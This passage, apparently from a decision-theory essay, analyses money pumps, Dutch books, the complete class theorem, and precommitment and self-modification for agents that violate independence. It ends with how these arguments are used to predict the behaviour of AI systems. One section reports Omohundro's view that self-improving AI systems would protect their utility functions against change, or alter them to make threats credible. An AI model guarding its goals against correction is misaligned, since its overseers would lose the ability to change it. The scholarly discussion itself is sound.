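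In a finite set, this rule always leaves at least one option, because covering is transitive and so cannot form a cycle as preference can. The rule also excludes paying for nothing whenever the agent prefers X to X⁻ and to everything it prefers X⁻ to.

But Mr. S.'s pairwise preferences don't require him to use this rule. Gustafsson mentions a rival that Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1970. It permits every option in the smallest groups such that the agent prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside it. Since A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ A⁻, all four results form one cycle, and the smallest such group contains all of them. Under Schwartz's rule, Mr. S. may therefore choose the policy of paying $25 for a post he could have kept for free. Whether he avoids the loss depends on how he chooses from a cycle, which an agent with transitive preferences never has to do.

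### A single choice between all the options

In 2013 Gustafsson argued against cyclic preferences without involving trades, on the ground that they can leave an agent with no unbeaten option. The head of department offers Mr. S. all three posts at once and makes him take one. Whichever he takes, he prefers another. If it is irrational to choose an option when one prefers another that is available, he cannot choose rationally. Gordon Tullock had argued the same way in 1964. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) discusses Gustafsson's argument.

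Foresight and resolve do not help Mr. S. here, because he has no later choices to predict or plan. The argument therefore also applies to an updateless agent with cyclic preferences between policies.

Levy objects that preferences between pairs of options need not settle what someone prefers when three are available together. Maurice's pairwise preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering form a cycle, but he may happily go to Rome when offered all three, which seems cultured and not cowardly. Gustafsson had answered a related worry by stipulating that the agent must choose something. Levy replies that this guarantees a choice but doesn't establish whether the agent would prefer another option in that situation.

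Redescribing the outcomes can remove Maurice's cycle, so Levy also considers someone who must treat "C rather than A" and "C rather than B" as equivalent, which makes the cycle genuine. This person might still regard "C rather than A or B" differently, and so choose A without wishing for C. That is possible, but it is hard to see why adding a third option should matter to someone for whom replacing one alternative with another makes no difference. Levy concludes only that the argument fails to show what is wrong with such cycles, not that they are rational.

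Levy also traces the argument to what economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, someone who has chosen one option over another must never choose the second when the first is available. The uncovered-choice rule violates the axiom, because Mr. S. takes A⁻ when the only alternative is B but may choose B when all four results are available. Anyone who relies on the rule must accept that it can be rational to choose B while preferring A, and so must reject the main premise of the one-shot argument.

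Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, goes further and denies that a single choice can involve a cycle. If Mr. S. chooses once among three posts, the one he takes counts as the one he most prefers. A cycle could come only from other, earlier choices, and then the case would extend over time. This argument assumes that choices determine preferences, a theory that Piper attributes to Davidson and colleagues but rejects in other work. If preferences are instead judgements about what is better, Mr. S. can take A while judging C to be better, and the objection fails.

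Piper's point is more useful as a description of what an outsider could learn about an agent. If all we know is that the agent picked one policy from a set, we have no evidence that its preferences are cyclic. This is close to Nesov's worry that the axioms have nothing to apply to when an agent makes only one choice. The one-shot argument resolves that worry only for agents that have preferences between policies they do not choose.

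### Different choices inside and outside a tree

A cyclic agent that keeps to its plans avoids the pump but does not become an expected utility maximiser. Take a version of the standard pump with a single fee, in which Mr. S. may trade A for C, then C for B, and finally B for A⁻. The uncovered-choice rule lets him plan to get B. If he is resolute, he makes the first two trades and then turns down A⁻. But if someone offered him B or A⁻ with no earlier trades, he would take A⁻, because he prefers it to B. An expected utility maximiser could not do both, since turning down A⁻ after the two trades requires u(B) ≥ u(A⁻), while preferring A⁻ when there were no earlier trades requires u(A⁻) > u(B).

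We can describe any single series of choices by giving its outcome the highest utility. Giving B the highest utility therefore describes his behaviour in the tree alone, but tells us little about him. The conflict appears when we compare his choices in different trees and describe the outcomes the same way throughout.

The resolute agent with the $1M/$3M preferences also chooses differently inside a decision tree than outside one, but unlike Mr. S., it needs no special rule to pick its plan.

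### Bets that lose money together

Dutch-book arguments use a sure loss to criticise degrees of belief. In an example from *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024), someone gives heads and tails a probability of 0.75 each. A ticket on either result pays $1 if that result comes up, so this person is willing to pay $0.75 for each ticket. A bookie sells them both tickets for $1.50, pays out $1 and makes $0.50 however the coin lands.

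The person might try to escape by scaling the prices down until they add up to $1, so that each ticket costs $0.50. Zollman and Dorst reply that doing this only with bookies merely hides the problem, and that if the person does it in every decision, their real degree of belief is 0.5. Zollman and Dorst also require that the bookie has no evidence the person lacks and cannot solve problems beyond the person's abilities, since otherwise a loss might reflect ignorance or limited computing power.

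The philosopher David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, thought a Dutch book matters because it reveals that someone has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, not because they might meet a bookie. Here the two tickets together are certain to pay $1, but the person values them at $1.50 in total when considering them separately.

Buying both tickets is already a single policy, and it is worse than buying neither however the coin lands. An updateless agent is therefore no more justified in choosing it than any other agent. But the agent will choose it only if it values the pair by adding up its prices for the two tickets. If it evaluates the pair as a whole, it will see that it would be paying $1.50 for a guaranteed $1, and decline.

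An agent that violates independence can use this way out. Suppose the agent with the $1M/$3M weights values small sums in proportion to their size and already owns both tickets. By itself, an even chance of $1 is worth 45.5 cents to this agent. If it priced the tickets separately, it would sell them for 46 cents each and receive 92 cents for a certain $1. If it compares whole policies, the values are:

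- keep both tickets: $1;
- sell one: $0.46 plus an even chance of $1, worth about $0.915;
- sell both: $0.92.

The agent keeps both tickets. The Dutch book shows that an agent should not choose a policy when another is better in every state, where a state is one complete way things might turn out, but it doesn't show that the agent's prices for separate tickets must add up to $1.

### Bets made before and after learning something

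A Dutch book can also consist of bets placed at different times. Under the rule of conditionalisation, an agent that learns E and nothing more should then give A the probability P(A and E)/P(E), calculated from its earlier probabilities. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the bets that exploit an agent that plans to update in any other way.

Suppose a doctor thinks a test has a 0.5 chance of coming back positive and that, if it does, the patient has a 0.8 chance of having the disease. But the doctor plans to adopt a probability of only 0.6 for the disease after a positive result, and a bookie knows this. The bookie offers two bets now and a third if the result is positive. The table shows what the doctor wins or loses.

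| | Positive, disease | Positive, no disease | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, now | +$20 | −$80 | $0 |
| Bet 2, now | +$10 | +$10 | −$10 |
| Bet 3, after a positive result | −$40 | +$60 | no bet |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

The doctor finds each bet fair when the bookie offers it. If the test is positive, bet 1 has an expected value of 0.8 × $20 − 0.2 × $80 = $0, and a negative result cancels it. Bet 2 is an even bet on an event with a probability of 0.5. Once the doctor's probability moves to 0.6, bet 3 has an expected value of 0.4 × $60 − 0.6 × $40 = $0. In general, if the earlier conditional probability is n, the planned one is r, and E has probability d, then the doctor's total for a $1 stake is d(r − n) whatever happens. If r exceeds n, the bookie takes the other side of each bet. The argument assumes that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will turn up and that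 the doctor will not mistake it for another.

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that the doctor would see the third bet coming and refuse the first two. Brian Skyrms replied in 1993 with a Dutch book that works on agents with foresight, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that it needs only weak assumptions about the agent's later rationality. To see how this can work with the numbers above, suppose the bookie will offer bet 3 after a positive result whether or not the doctor has taken the others. The doctor expects to accept it then, although by present probabilities the prospect of doing so is worth −$10. Refusing bets 1 and 2 would not prevent that. If the bookie adds $1 to each of them, the doctor has reason to take both, and loses $8 for certain.

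An agent that chooses a whole policy avoids this loss. By its prior, accepting bet 3 after a positive result has an expected value of −$10, so its policy is to refuse. It bets after a positive result as though the probability were 0.8, although it never updates. In ordinary cases, an updateless expected utility maximiser therefore behaves like an agent that conditionalises, and the Dutch book gives it no reason to update. The two behave differently when Omega asks for $100, but the policy of paying Omega does not lose money in every state. An updateless agent that violates independence is also safe from a sure loss, as long as it never ranks a policy above one that does better in every state.

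Philosophers also disagree about what the Dutch book shows about agents that do change their probabilities. David Christensen holds that beliefs at two different times need be no more consistent than the beliefs of two different people. Briggs answers that nobody could reason or plan without some coherence between earlier and later beliefs.

Yet Briggs does not accept every argument of this kind. A similar book exploits people who violate Reflection, the principle that one's present probability for something should equal the probability one expects to have for it later. Christensen imagines a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it would be foolish to become 99% sure already. Briggs concludes that the book against Reflection reveals only self-doubt, a suspicion that one's own beliefs are incoherent, while the book for conditionalisation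 reveals actual incoherence.

*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012) replies that Briggs's test for telling these apart sets the bar for coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. It concludes that we should reject all diachronic Dutch book arguments, including the one for conditionalisation. Rabinowicz compares the Dutch book against Reflection to his pump with repeated offers, since both need a persistent exploiter, and uses the comparison to question more generally whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

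### The complete class theorem

Dutch books leave only one requirement on the choice of a policy, which is to avoid dominated policies. A policy is dominated if another is never worse and is better in some state. The complete class theorem shows how close this requirement is to expected utility theory. In *Complete Class*, abramdemski (2018) prefers the theorem to Dutch books and money pumps because it criticises a choice on the basis of a better option the agent actually has, not a hypothetical exploiter.

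Suppose there are finitely many states and finitely many basic policies, and that each policy has a known utility in each state. The agent may also choose between policies at random, and a random choice counts in each state as the average of the utilities it might yield, weighted by their chances. Then:

- a policy that maximises expected utility for a prior that gives every state some probability is undominated;
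- every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some prior.

The first part is true because a policy that dominated another would have higher expected utility on any such prior. An example with two states shows why the second part is true. Policy P has utility 1 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, Q has 10 and 1, and R has 2 in both.

```
utility in state 2
 10 |  P
  9 |     .
  8 |        .
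  7 |           .
  6 |              .
  5 |                 .
  4 |                    .
  3 |                       .
  2 |     R                    .
  1 |                             Q
    +--1--2--3--4--5--6--7--8--9--10--  utility in state 1
```

Neither P nor Q dominates R. But no prior makes R the best choice, because under any prior P or Q has an expected utility of at least 5.5. The theorem therefore implies that some policy dominates R. Tossing a fair coin between P and Q does, since it gives 5.5 in both states. The undominated policies are the points on the dotted line, including its ends.

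If the agent chooses any point on that line, the points that would dominate it lie above it, to its right, or both, and none of them is available. The available policies form a convex region, because the agent can mix any two of them, so a straight line must separate that region from the dominating points. Here the separating line is the dotted one, on which the two utilities add up to 11. It gives the states equal weight, so the chosen policy maximises expected utility for a prior of one half on each state. The weights can never be negative, because the dominating points extend without limit upwards and to the right. With more states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent separates the dominating points from the available region.

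If the set of options is infinite, the prior may have to give some states zero probability, as one of abramdemski's readers showed. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for heads and receives a penalty of (1 − p)² on heads or p² on tails. Announcing zero is undominated, because any other announcement gets a larger penalty on tails. But zero is the best forecast only for someone certain of tails, whose prior gives heads zero probability.

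### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem starts with numerical utilities and assumes that a random choice is worth the average of its possible results. An agent that violates independence may reject this assumption. Suppose R gave 5.3 in both states. The coin toss between P and Q would still dominate R by the theorem's standard, because its average is 5.5. But the agent with the $1M/$3M weights values an even chance of 1 or 10 at 1 + 9 × 0.455, or about 5.1, so it prefers R. It need not regret this, because the coin toss could leave it with 1.

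*Complete Class* obtains the utilities by applying the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which assumes independence, within each state. It then sketches a way to do without the axiom by making the result of each coin toss part of the state. It suggests that the agent can then remove any violation of independence by switching to a policy that dominates its current one.

The $1M/$3M preferences are a counterexample. When each state specifies the results of both the draw and the coin toss, dominance compares the policies state by state, not by the averages that made R look worse. If the draw succeeds, keeping the toss gives $3M in one state and nothing in the other, while swapping gives $1M in both. If the draw fails, both policies give nothing. Neither policy dominates the other, so an agent can have these preferences without choosing a dominated policy.

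The reader who gave the forecasting example also objected to how abramdemski applies the theorem to groups, by replacing states with people. The reader argued that the theorem shows only that we can describe an undominated choice as maximising a weighted sum, not that the group has to choose that way. The reader's example was a bargaining rule much like Alice and Bob's, which multiplies people's utilities.

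Each of the couple's two choices maximises some weighted sum, but no single pair of weights for Alice and Bob produces both. In a direct choice, they prefer Boston, which gives Alice 2 and Bob 5, to Atlanta, which gives them 4 and 2. A weighted sum favours Boston only if Alice's weight is less than 1.5 times Bob's. With an 80% chance of California, they prefer the policy of otherwise moving to Atlanta, which gives them 2.4 and 8.4, to that of otherwise moving to Boston, which gives them 2 and 9. A weighted sum favours this policy only if Alice's weight is more than 1.5 times Bob's.

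The prior that the theorem gives to fit an agent's choice in one problem may also differ from the prior it gives for the next. Expected utility theory requires the same prior and the same utilities in every problem. An agent that chooses only one policy in its life cannot violate this further requirement, so the theorem comes close to settling what its choice must look like, provided that the agent accepts the averaging of random choices.

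### Many independent gambles

An agent that evaluates all its choices together may have to act much like an expected utility maximiser for a different reason. *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (Armstrong, 2009) replaces independence with weaker conditions and considers an agent that will face many gambles. Means and standard deviations below are in units of a utility function that the agent must have settled on beforehand.

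- If a gamble's spread is small enough compared with its mean, the agent values it at close to its mean. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the agent prefers any gamble with mean μ > 0 and a standard deviation below δμ to a sure (1 − ε)μ.
- The agent does not love risk. It never prefers a gamble with a positive mean to getting that mean for sure.
- The gambles are independent of each other. Their means are all above some fixed positive number β, and their standard deviations are all below some fixed K.

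If there are enough gambles, the agent must then accept ones that make up almost all of the total mean on offer. Because the variances of independent gambles add, the total of n gambles has a standard deviation below K√n. Its mean is above nβ, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is less than K/(β√n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For a large enough n, the agent therefore prefers accepting every gamble to getting (1 − ε) of the total mean for certain. If it refused gambles that made up more than a share ε of the total mean, the rest would have a mean below (1 − ε) of the total. Since the agent does not love risk, it would like the rest no more than getting their mean for certain, and so less than accepting every gamble.

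Suppose a cautious agent values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent trials. It prefers 26 cents to an even chance of $1, which it values at 25 cents, but its preference reverses if each option is replaced by an even chance of getting that option or a sure $1. This violates independence. The agent also refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, because it values that gamble at −$47.50. If it considered 10,000 such independent gambles one at a time, it would refuse them all. But their total has a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $10,500, and the agent values the whole set at about $44,000, so it would much rather choose a policy of accepting them all than one of refusing them all.

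This supports Thoma's earlier point that risk-averse agents with a wide enough view behave much like expected utility maximisers, but its conditions exclude many cases. If one event, such as a market crash, decides many of the gambles at once, their risks do not cancel out. A series of ever larger gambles can exceed the limit on the standard deviation. The agent may also keep refusing a small share of the gambles offered, possibly including the ones it dislikes most. The result does not cover the agent with the $1M/$3M weights, because that agent sometimes seeks risk. If it values money in proportion to the amount, it values a 1% chance of $100 at about $6.70.

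## Arguments from precommitment and self-modification

An agent benefits from choosing the best policy only if it carries the policy out. Resolute and updateless agents do so because of the way they choose at each node. A sophisticated agent can get the same result by binding itself, that is, by making later departures from its plan impossible or unattractive. It can use an outside device, such as a contract with a penalty, or it can change itself. Some writers expect an agent that can change itself to end up maximising expected utility. If they are right, self-improvement would lead such an agent to satisfy independence even if no one ever tried to exploit it.

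### The price of binding

In the $1M/$3M tree, the $1,000 fee is effectively the price of a commitment device, and a resolute agent has the same commitment without paying. Suppose the device locks the agent into keeping the coin toss after a successful draw, and the agent has no other way to avoid swapping it for $1M. The sophisticated agent's choice then depends on the price and the timing.

| Device | Sophisticated agent | Resulting prospect |
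|---|---|---|
| Free, before the draw | binds itself | 1/3 chance of $3M |
| Up to about $142,000, before the draw | buys it | 1/3 chance of $3M, less the price |
| More than that, before the draw | does not buy it, and later swaps | 2/3 chance of $1M |
| Any price, after a successful draw | does not want it, and swaps | 2/3 chance of $1M |

If the agent can bind itself for free, the exploiter fails, because it can never charge more than the cheapest rival device costs. If the device is cheap but not free, the agent still ends up worse off by its price in every state than if it had declined twice. If the device is too expensive, the agent avoids a sure loss but gets a prospect it likes less than the one it started with.

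After a successful draw, the agent would refuse the device even if it were free. If it had already bound itself, it would pay up to about $90,000 for its release, because it values the toss at about $910,000. The device must therefore be irrevocable or cost more than that to escape. A contract with a $100,000 penalty for swapping would work, and the agent would never have to pay the penalty. If the exploiter raised its offer to $1.4M, the penalty would have to exceed about $490,000.

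Gustafsson makes the same reply about agents that constrain themselves as about agents that revise their preferences. If doing so costs enough, they are back in the original pump. In the $1M/$3M tree, the price doesn't have to be prohibitive, since an agent whose own device for binding itself costs $5,000 will pay the exploiter $1,000 instead. By Preferential Invulnerability, if even one such tree is possible, the preferences are irrational in every situation, even for agents that can in fact bind themselves for free.

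This is convincing for contracts and other devices. Someone could charge for a silent resolution only if they could detect it, as the billionaire in the toxin puzzle can. Such a detector seems possible, and Gustafsson's argument requires only that possibility. But his argument gives an agent no practical reason to change its preferences if the agent can bind itself for free in the situations it expects to face.

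### What has to be true for an agent to change itself

An argument that an agent will choose to bind or rewrite itself needs five assumptions.

1. The option exists before the relevant information arrives. The agent with the $1M/$3M preferences wants to keep the toss only while the draw might still fail, so a later device is useless to it.
2. The agent foresees the tree. A naive agent expects to keep the toss anyway and would not spend a dollar on binding. A sophisticated agent that first hears of the swap after the draw has had no reason to prepare.
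3. The agent judges the change by its present preferences. If it used the preferences it would have afterwards, almost any change could look good. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*) imagines an arsonist giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. By the new goal the change is a success, but it defeats the old one.
4. The cost is low enough. Above about $142,000, the agent would rather remain as it is. The cost includes any harm that the change does in other decisions.
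5. The agent knows which choices it will face, or can at least give them probabilities. Otherwise it cannot compare the gains from a change in some situations with the losses in others.

Mr. S. has no best plan to bind himself to, because his preferences form a cycle. He would also need something like the uncovered-choice rule to choose a plan.

### A new policy or new preferences

An agent can rewrite itself to follow a particular policy, or it can give itself new preferences and use them to decide each case. The results can differ. Suppose the agent with the $1M/$3M preferences is equally likely to face either of two problems. In one, it must get through the draw before choosing between $1M and the coin toss. In the other, it has the same choice with no draw. Before learning which problem it will face, it can bind itself for free.

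With the rank-dependent form of its weights, the value of a prospect is w(chance of at least $1M) + w(chance of $3M).

| After a successful draw | With no draw | Chance of at least $1M | Chance of $3M | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | $1M | 5/6 | 0 | 0.718 |
| toss | toss | 5/12 | 5/12 | 0.799 |
| $1M | toss | 7/12 | 1/4 | 0.803 |
| toss | $1M | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.805 |

Without binding, the agent would take the $1M in both problems. It could do better by rewriting its preferences so that it always preferred the toss. But its best policy is to keep the toss after the draw and take the $1M if there is no draw. An expected utility maximiser would choose this way only if it were indifferent between $1M and the toss, since its preference between them would be the same in both problems.

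An agent that can bind itself for free can therefore carry out the plan that is best by its original preferences, which still violate independence. If the agent could buy either change, it would pay about $7,000 more for the policy than for a permanent preference for the toss.

If the chance of facing the problem with the draw were below about 12%, a permanent preference for the toss would be worse for the agent than no change. The agent would gain from the new preference after a draw, but it would lose more in the likelier case where it could have taken the $1M.

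### Self-improvement and expected utility

Omohundro argues that almost all sufficiently powerful AI systems will converge on the same basic design as they learn and improve themselves.

1. An agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule. To be exploited is to lose resources with no compensating benefit by one's own values.
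2. Economic competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting.
3. A system that examines its own structure will consider every possible weakness, and will remove them all if this is not too expensive.
4. In the limit, it will behave as a rational economic agent.

An earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), had identified John von Neumann's work on microeconomics as the source of the design on which such systems converge.

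The argument does not justify the step from removing a weakness to adopting particular preferences. A sophisticated agent that foresees the $1M/$3M tree has a reason to change itself, but by its own preferences, the best change is to make sure that it keeps the toss after the draw. Once it has done so, it can't be exploited in that tree. To conclude that it would adopt preferences that satisfy independence, one would have to show that this takes fewer resources or is more reliable than adopting a policy. That may be true of an agent that cannot anticipate many of its choices or compare whole policies, but it does not follow from the theorem.

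Omohundro also expects systems to protect their utility functions, because a future self with other goals would serve the present goals badly. He allows a few exceptions. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict might add a desire for costly retribution to its utility function and show the change to its opponent to make its threat credible. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, similarly suggest that an artificial general intelligence might change its utility function to cooperate and bargain better. In these cases, the agent still maximises expected utility after the change, but it adopts the new utility function to serve its old goals.

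### Whether agents gain by completing their preferences

John Wentworth and David Lorell give a more detailed argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, about agents that cannot compare some of their options. They picture such an agent as a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
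|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. If they both gave up these vetoes, they could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

Such a contract may still be bad for one of them. Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and receive a single offer, which is pepperoni with probability 3/4 and anchovy otherwise. The table gives the chance of ending up with each pizza and the expected utilities.

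| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives up his, and David does so with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |

David loses under the simple contract because the two parties give up anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract so that the chance of anchovy stays the same and the only effect is to replace some mushroom with pepperoni, a change both parties like. They argue that this is possible whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Such an agent has a reason to complete its preferences in advance, and once it has no such reason left, a utility function can describe its preferences.

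That utility function only ranks the pizzas. The proof sorts them into groups and numbers the groups, without considering how the agent compares lotteries. The agent with the $1M/$3M preferences already ranks $0, $1M and $3M in this way, so the result gives it no reason to satisfy independence. Wentworth and Lorell also list several problems with their argument. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they also planned ahead when trading, the value of a pizza would depend on what they could later exchange it for, and would change as they learned more. The contract would then probably have to specify a policy instead of fixed preferences. And if the two expected different offers, they might not find a contract that suited them both.

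Elliott Thornley replied that the gain comes from the rule for trading rather than from gaps in the preferences. He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never makes a series of trades if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. The agent chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series. Suppose it holds mushroom and knows it can trade first for anchovy and then for pepperoni. It will not keep the mushroom, because pepperoni is better by both utility functions. It makes the first trade and ends up with anchovy or pepperoni, without any contract.

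The rule also forbids the agent to settle for something worse than an option it has already turned down. What it may choose therefore depends on its past, which violates Decision-Tree Separability. But it never has to act against a strict preference, because its past only rules out some of the options it cannot compare. Mr. S., however, can keep A only by refusing C when he prefers it.

Wentworth objected that real agents often don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that an agent can assign probabilities to the possible offers. If there is a 50% chance that the agent can later trade anchovy for pepperoni, and it would make that trade with probability p, then trading mushroom for anchovy is equivalent to taking a lottery that gives pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. The agent may or may not prefer this lottery to mushroom, but neither choice has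 to be dominated.

He also points out that an agent that does not look ahead will not notice what it has missed, and so has no reason to change. In his view, Wentworth and Lorell have shown only that a far-sighted designer may do well to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Even this depends on which offers are likely. Suppose that choosing anchovy over mushroom would forgo a better anchovy pizza half the time, and that choosing mushroom would forgo a better mushroom pizza the other half. An agent that chooses mushroom with probability p then misses the better version of what it chose with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is.

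Thornley's reply removes the pressure on an agent to complete its preferences, but he admits that it doesn't show that the agent would keep them incomplete. If an agent cannot compare two options, it could come to prefer one of them without making any choice that it now dislikes, so it may have no reason to resist the change.

### Becoming updateless from a certain date

Binding also raises the question of which of the agent's successive selves chooses the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has worked on decision theories for self-modifying agents, discusses an agent that follows causal decision theory. This theory evaluates actions by what they would cause. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1M in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Under causal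 decision theory, the agent should take both, since its choice cannot change what is already in the boxes.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that can rewrite itself before the predictor examines it can cause the $1M to be in the closed box by becoming an agent that takes only that box. Rewriting itself has no such effect if the predictor examined it the day before. Yudkowsky worked out that such an agent, if it started running on July 11, 2018, would turn itself into one that takes one box when the prediction resulted from contact with it after that date, and both boxes otherwise. He concluded that self-modification does not remove the conflict between the agent's choices at different times and "just makes one temporal self win out over all the others".

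The same is true of binding in the $1M/$3M tree. An agent that binds itself before the draw acts on its earlier ranking. If the agent had come into existence just after a successful draw, it would have taken the $1M, and might have bound itself to do so. The agent's ability to bind itself therefore does not show which ranking it should act on.

Yudkowsky thinks that a good decision theory should not produce such conflicts. He compares them to 2 + 2 being 4 in Dallas and 3 in Minneapolis. But he makes the comparison for an agent whose information and values have not changed, whereas the agent in the tree learns that the draw has succeeded. Updateless and updating agents disagree about whether this should affect its choice.

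Self-modification gives limited support to Garrabrant's claim that reflectively stable agents are updateless. Before Omega tosses its coin, an expected utility maximiser that updates would pay up to $4,950 to bind itself to hand over $100 on tails, so it has a reason to become updateless about what it has yet to learn. But if it already knows that the coin landed tails, rewriting itself to pay would only lose it $100. An agent that modifies itself therefore still acts on what it learnt before the change, whereas the kind of agent Wei Dai proposed uses a prior from before any observation.

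The Omega example also shows that an agent can satisfy independence and still pay for a commitment it could have carried out for free.

### Whether the value of binding bears on unbound choice

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend agents that do badly because they cannot bind themselves. In their central example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may eat the pieces she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a version in which the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10.

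Suppose Eve is certain that taking one piece will not influence whether she takes the others. If she is going to take only finitely many others, another piece does no harm. If she is going to take infinitely many, she will lose her place in the Garden anyway and may as well have more apple. She therefore takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have given her 0. If she could bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in the Garden.

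Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve should take every piece if she cannot bind herself. They compare her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Each adviser is right to recommend taking it, although together they ruin her. They conclude that agents like Eve are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". An ordinary plan would not help her, because after a million pieces she would still have good reason to take one more.

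The binding also has to be extremely secure. They credit Jamie Dreier with observing that if Eve had even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

This defence relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle: a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. He rejects the principle because adding an option to bind creates a different decision problem. Eve would be all right in that problem, but this does not make her ruin in the original one any less troubling. He gives the similar case of a man who must choose between two cities while Death, an excellent predictor, waits in the one where it expects to find him. If the man could choose by tossing a coin that Death could not predict, he would have a 50% chance of survival. But that would not justify a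 bad rule for choosing when he has no coin.

Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, that a decision rule is not at fault if no rule could avoid the bad result without binding. Eve cannot use this excuse, because some rules do avoid it. His own example is cohesive decision theory, on which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do. For each comprehensive strategy s, which assigns an act to every decision problem, the agent calculates

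CoEU(s) = Σ c₀(w : s)·u₀(w),

where c₀(w : s) is its initial probability for the world w on the supposition that it follows s, and u₀ is its initial utility function. It then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes. The agent needs no willpower and no earlier plan, so the theory is close to updateless choice. Meacham acknowledges some awkward results. An alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at a bar without drinking should go there, even if she expects to drink, because the theory evaluates strategies as if she will follow them.

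The same disagreement affects the $1M/$3M tree, but neither view makes independence a requirement. The sophisticated agent loses $1,000 there only because it cannot bind itself for less. If the Binding Principle is true, this loss does not count against the way the agent chooses. If Meacham is right, the loss does count, but the agent can correct the fault by choosing as it would have bound itself to choose. It could use his method with its own ranking of prospects in place of expected utility, and still violate independence.

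Gustafsson instead blames the preferences, since they prevent the agent from carrying out the plan of walking away. Eve's case challenges this diagnosis. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares her position to having intransitive preferences, and points out that agents in such cases are vulnerable to a money pump although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. Gustafsson's argument about endless offers does not protect her, because it relies on the agent being able to end the series by refusing once, and Satan keeps offering Eve more apple whatever she does.

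## What the arguments show about artificial agents

Gustafsson uses money pumps to judge preferences. Some writers on AI use them to predict behaviour, with an argument like this:

1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to exploitation.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to exploitation.
3. So highly capable AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

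Omohundro's argument about self-improving systems is an early application of money-pump reasoning to artificial agents. Gustafsson can dismiss the objection that an agent may never meet an exploiter, because he thinks rationality should not depend on luck. That reply does not help us predict how artificial agents will behave, since such predictions depend on what a system is likely to meet. They also have to account for systems that avoid losses by keeping to their plans.

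### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a well-known statement of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He begins with a standard pump against cyclic preferences, in which someone pays a penny to switch from mushroom pizza to pineapple, then to onion and back to mushroom. As with Mr. S., foresight is enough to prevent this.

For independence, Yudkowsky uses a variant of the Allais preferences. Many people prefer a sure $1M to a 90% chance of $5M, but prefer a 45% chance of $5M to a 50% chance of $1M. Each option in the second pair is equivalent to a fair coin flip between nothing and the option with the same prize in the first pair. In his example, a switch selects either the sure $1M or the 90% gamble, and starts at the sure $1M. If a fair coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing, and if it lands tails, the agent gets whatever the switch selects.

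1. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble, because it prefers a 45% chance of $5M to a 50% chance of $1M.
2. The coin lands tails.
3. The agent now prefers the sure $1M, so it pays another penny to move the switch back.

The agent has paid two pennies to end up with the original setting. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have paid one penny for nothing, so leaving the switch alone would have been better either way.

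The third step assumes that the agent chooses node by node. Yudkowsky introduces it with the words "Having observed the coin and updated on its state", and from then on the agent ignores the possibility of heads. Garrabrant was criticising this passage when he argued that updateless agents need not satisfy independence. A resolute or updateless agent pays the first penny, refuses to pay the second, and ends up with the 45% chance of $5M that it wanted. A sophisticated agent foresees the third step and leaves the switch alone, although an exploiter could still charge it in advance for a promise not to offer the second move.

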